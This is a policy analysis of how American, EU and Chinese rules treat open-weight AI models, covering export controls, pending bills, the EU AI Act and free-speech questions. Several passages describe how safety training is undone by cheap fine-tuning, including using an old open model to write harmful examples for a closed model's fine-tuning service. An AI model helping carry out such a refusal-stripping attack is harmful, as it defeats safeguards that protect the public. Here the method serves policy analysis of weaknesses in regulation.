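As of early December 2026, neither American federal law nor EU law bans publishing a model's weights. Since 2024, American officials have produced an advisory report, an export rule and several bills related to the subject, and China has drafted its own export controls. These measures differ in whom they bind and when they apply, but none can do much about a model that people have already downloaded.

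### American policy before 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence about the risks and to be ready to restrict particular models if warranted.

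The report was not binding. Monitoring costs little and avoids banning useful models based on a guess, but it can improve only decisions about future models.

In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first American export controls on model weights. It required a licence to send many countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer makes during training. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes an exemption for any model that had been "published", which covered every open-weight model. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, so each stronger open release would have exempted some closed models.

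The Commerce Department made this choice deliberately, writing that the benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic because of that choice. That is fair for open weights, but requiring a licence for closed weights still had a purpose, since a developer that keeps its weights private can still sell them to a foreign buyer or have them stolen.

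The exemption also gave some foreign developers a reason to publish. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the rule extended American control to advanced models trained abroad on American-controlled chips, unless the developer made the weights public. A company in a country that was not among America's closest allies could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights.

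The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. No company ever had to comply with the part about weights, so the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first American export control that stopped people from using a model. Nobody had published the weights of either model.

### The bills before Congress

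The administration's first step on testing in 2026 was an executive order, signed by President Trump around the start of June, that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The bill applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a university or a small startup could have published a powerful model without being covered.

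By December, three stronger proposals had replaced that draft at the centre of the debate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Coverage depended on thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The framework had to cover the security of the model's weights, and unauthorised access to weights counted as a reportable safety incident, according to *Congress Moves at Tech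 Pace*. These two provisions make sense for a closed model but have little effect once a developer has released the weights publicly, because no download is then unauthorised.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the 2026 pace of releases, developers could publish several generations of open models in that time.

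A regulator that approves the release of open weights cannot reverse a mistake, because a later halting order could make the developer remove its download page but would not stop existing copies. Before approving an open model, the regulator would therefore need to test it as users could alter it, with its refusals removed and after further training. OpenAI did this voluntarily with gpt-oss.

Even a careful regulator may misjudge an open model. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) that nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities, and that an open model that passes a badly designed test spreads worldwide.

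California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers liable when their models caused or materially enabled critical harms, and required them to build in a way to shut a model down completely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the dispute over how the shutdown requirement would affect open-source development. The final text met this concern by excluding downloaded copies and covering only those under the developer's control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. The SAFE draft would raise a similar liability issue if a model caused harm after strangers had retrained it. A developer that expected to be held liable for their changes would have good reason not to publish the weights.

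The best open models come from China, where an American regulator cannot approve or block a release. If the Chinese company Moonshot published a model without American approval, the regulator could act only against companies that hosted or used it in the United States.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act already binds developers of general-purpose models, including foreign ones that supply the European market. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties. That documentation matters less when people can download the model and examine it directly.

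The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit in the American export rule, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering, whether or not the weights are open. The Act doesn't forbid them to publish the weights, but they may find it hard to reduce serious risks from copies they can't monitor.

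The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, this means taking down the download page, and no provision disables copies already downloaded. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

People who modify a model have duties only if they change it a great deal. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, they normally become the provider of a new model if their training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. A common rule of thumb shows how far ordinary fine-tuning falls below that line:

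training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.8 × 10²³. Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on a file the size of the one Zhan and colleagues used on GPT-4, with 87,743 tokens and three passes:

6 × 70 billion × 87,743 × 3 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations

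This is about 2.5 million times below the limit, so neither removing a model's refusals nor putting the result online makes someone a provider under this test. The Commission had a reasonable motive, since a lower limit would have put thousands of small businesses under rules written for large laboratories. But the limit is based on how much work someone did, and safety training takes very little work to undo.

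### China's draft export controls

China's leaders often call for both openness and control in the same speech. In July 2026, a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, then for security and controllability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that people who heard only the call for openness misread him. The Chinese government can stop companies from publishing weights at any time, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change them, because the state already watches Chinese networks closely and the strongest models need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

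Chinese officials were considering limits even then. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai shortly before Xi's speech, and CNAS reports that the options included barring public release. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, predicted a three-tier system in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

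The draft that followed on October 16 adds 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited ones include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Exporters can still send restricted technologies abroad if they comply with the rules. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft targets the highest-ranked general models.

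Beijing's proposed rules would leave most AI technology freely exportable and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although the ministry was taking comments until November 15. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

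In its June order, the US Commerce Department counted a foreigner's use of a hosted Claude model as an export. The draft from China's commerce ministry would leave foreigners' access through APIs, websites and apps uncontrolled, but would regulate transferring the technology itself or installing it on servers abroad. The Chinese approach fits the technical facts better, because a provider can cut off a foreign user but can't retrieve weights after transferring them.

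| Measure | Whom it binds | When it acts | Models already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Nobody | As evidence of risk builds up | No effect |
| US export rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Holders of closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Before the weights go abroad | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers | Through safety frameworks and evaluations | No means of recall |
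| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | Before release | No means of recall |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Frontier developers | Before internal use and before release | A halting order could stop hosted copies only |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers, and people who retrain a model on a very large scale | From the time a model reaches the EU market | The Commission can ask for a recall, which private copies would escape |
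| China's draft export controls | Exporters of listed technology | Before transfer abroad | Outside the controls |

### Chokepoints

Nobody can take back a published file, so several writers would put controls at chokepoints, the few places that most developers or users have to pass through. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them there. The chokepoints usually proposed are advanced chips, cloud computing, sites that host models, and tests before release.

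Chip supply affects both the training of new models and the running of very large ones. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* calls computing power the deciding factor now that Chinese and American models are close to parity. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese founders have said the chip shortage leaves them about two years behind, while benchmarks show a gap of only a few months. The founders may have been thinking of more than test scores. Chip controls can also encourage open releases. Webster notes that a company short of chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets customers run the model on hardware they find themselves.

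Cloud companies could check who rents large amounts of computing and report suspicious training runs. SB 1047 would have required them to monitor customers' AI development, which the Carnegie Endowment says raised fears of surveillance. These checks would also miss small jobs, such as writing the harmful examples for the 2023 experiment, which cost about $2 in computing. No cloud company could tell that job from ordinary work without reading what its customers' models write.

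Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take models down, which helps against casual misuse, but copies remain elsewhere. Testing before release is the only one of the four that deals with the model itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on the results, though this works only for developers who take part. A developer might publish one model in full and offer another only through an API.

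One advantage of regulating chokepoints is that it targets what companies are accused of doing. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the American government's complaints in July concerned fraudulent API accounts and smuggled chips. A ban on publishing weights would not have addressed either.

*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, objects more broadly that restricting one supplier may not control a capability, but only decide who can get it easily. The same objection applies to most crime prevention, yet making something harder to get does reduce the number of people who get it. Delay also has value, and may be enough for a defender who needs five months to fix a flaw. Just Security concedes that export controls may gain time, but doubts that they can decide who leads in AI once open releases have spread the work around the world.

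### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a submission to the NTIA's study, argued that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

The argument for a free-speech right to publish weights rests on a dispute from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle, but export law required a licence. A panel of federal appeals judges held that the code was expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government settled before they did. An essay in Lawfare that argues against such a right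 notes that the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court reached a similar view of source code.

Weights are a harder case than Snuffle because programmers can read source code and learn ideas from it, while a reader can learn almost nothing from a list of billions of numbers until a computer runs it. Another essay in Lawfare replies that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to protection as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The essay accepts that the government can regulate AI systems, so the dispute is over how precisely a law must identify what it restricts.

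The free-speech objection is weaker against narrower laws. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written by legal scholars who disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, calls the free-speech case against the bill "quite weak". A law that requires a developer to test a model or take care with it is narrower than a ban on publishing it.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The classic requirements come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which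 held that the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and leave the final decision to a judge. Those conditions would protect developers from indefinite delay, but they would be difficult for a regulator to meet if it needed months to find out what a model could do.

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so OpenAI could still reject a training file or Hugging Face delete a model.

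### Dependence on other countries

Governments without a leading laboratory of their own object to these rules because officials in Washington and Beijing would decide which models everyone else may have. After the June order, open weights looked like protection against that, and foreign developers advertised them as such.

The protection is partial. An essay in Lawfare compares Chinese open models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries two decades ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its supplier, and needed years and a second Chinese company to recover some bargaining power. The essay argues that open weights are similar because they are nearly free but useless without everything around them. The comparison slightly overstates the dependence, because a company can replace an open model far more easily than a country can replace its telephone network,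 provided that an equally good model exists.

Beijing's October draft made that proviso more important. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models, which would affect foreign governments and companies that rely on them. A bank in Brazil that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it whatever Beijing decides. But it could lose access to the next version, and a model that nobody updates falls behind within months.

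American restrictions would make this worse for countries that want a choice of suppliers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries take the lead in open models. The three bills in Congress could have this effect without mentioning open weights, if approval were much harder to get for models that developers cannot withdraw after release.

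### What the rules would do about training data

Every law and bill in the table either exempts existing copies of models or has no way to reach them. The measures debated in July have the same gap. An attacker can therefore use an old model such as Llama 2 to write harmful examples for a closed model's fine-tuning service.

Even new models can fall below the thresholds and still be used for this attack. By the rule of thumb above, training Llama 2 70B took about a twelfth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than a hundredth of the limit in the January 2025 export rule. A developer could publish a new model of that size without reaching either threshold. A threshold based on dangerous capability would do no better, because a model can write usable training examples without much dangerous knowledge.

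Lawmakers could instead try to ban models that don't refuse requests. They would have to define how much refusal is enough and justify requiring researchers, novelists and makers of content filters to get a licence for a mediocre model. A ban would also achieve little, since attackers have other sources of training data.

A rule on fine-tuning services would be much easier to enforce, because the provider runs the training. The EU's requirement to reduce systemic risks plausibly already covers these services for the largest closed models, and an American safety framework could include a similar rule. Such a rule would apply to training data from any source, open or not.

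Supporters of the bills can fairly reply that they want to prevent the release of a model that can attack a power grid or help make a biological weapon, and that they never meant to stop somebody from writing 340 harmful examples. If approval before release stopped even one such model, its failure to deal with Llama 2 would hardly matter.

Old copies also matter less for those larger harms than for the data route. Llama 2 is no use for attacking a modern browser, and today's open models will become less useful for it as defenders fix the flaws those models can find. Rules that apply only to new models would therefore cover more of the hacking danger each year. This is less true of biology, where a working method may stay dangerous for decades. Llama 2 can write an example of a model complying with a harmful request as well now as it could in 2023, so the data route gives neither supporters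 nor opponents of the bills a good argument about whether to restrict the newest open models.
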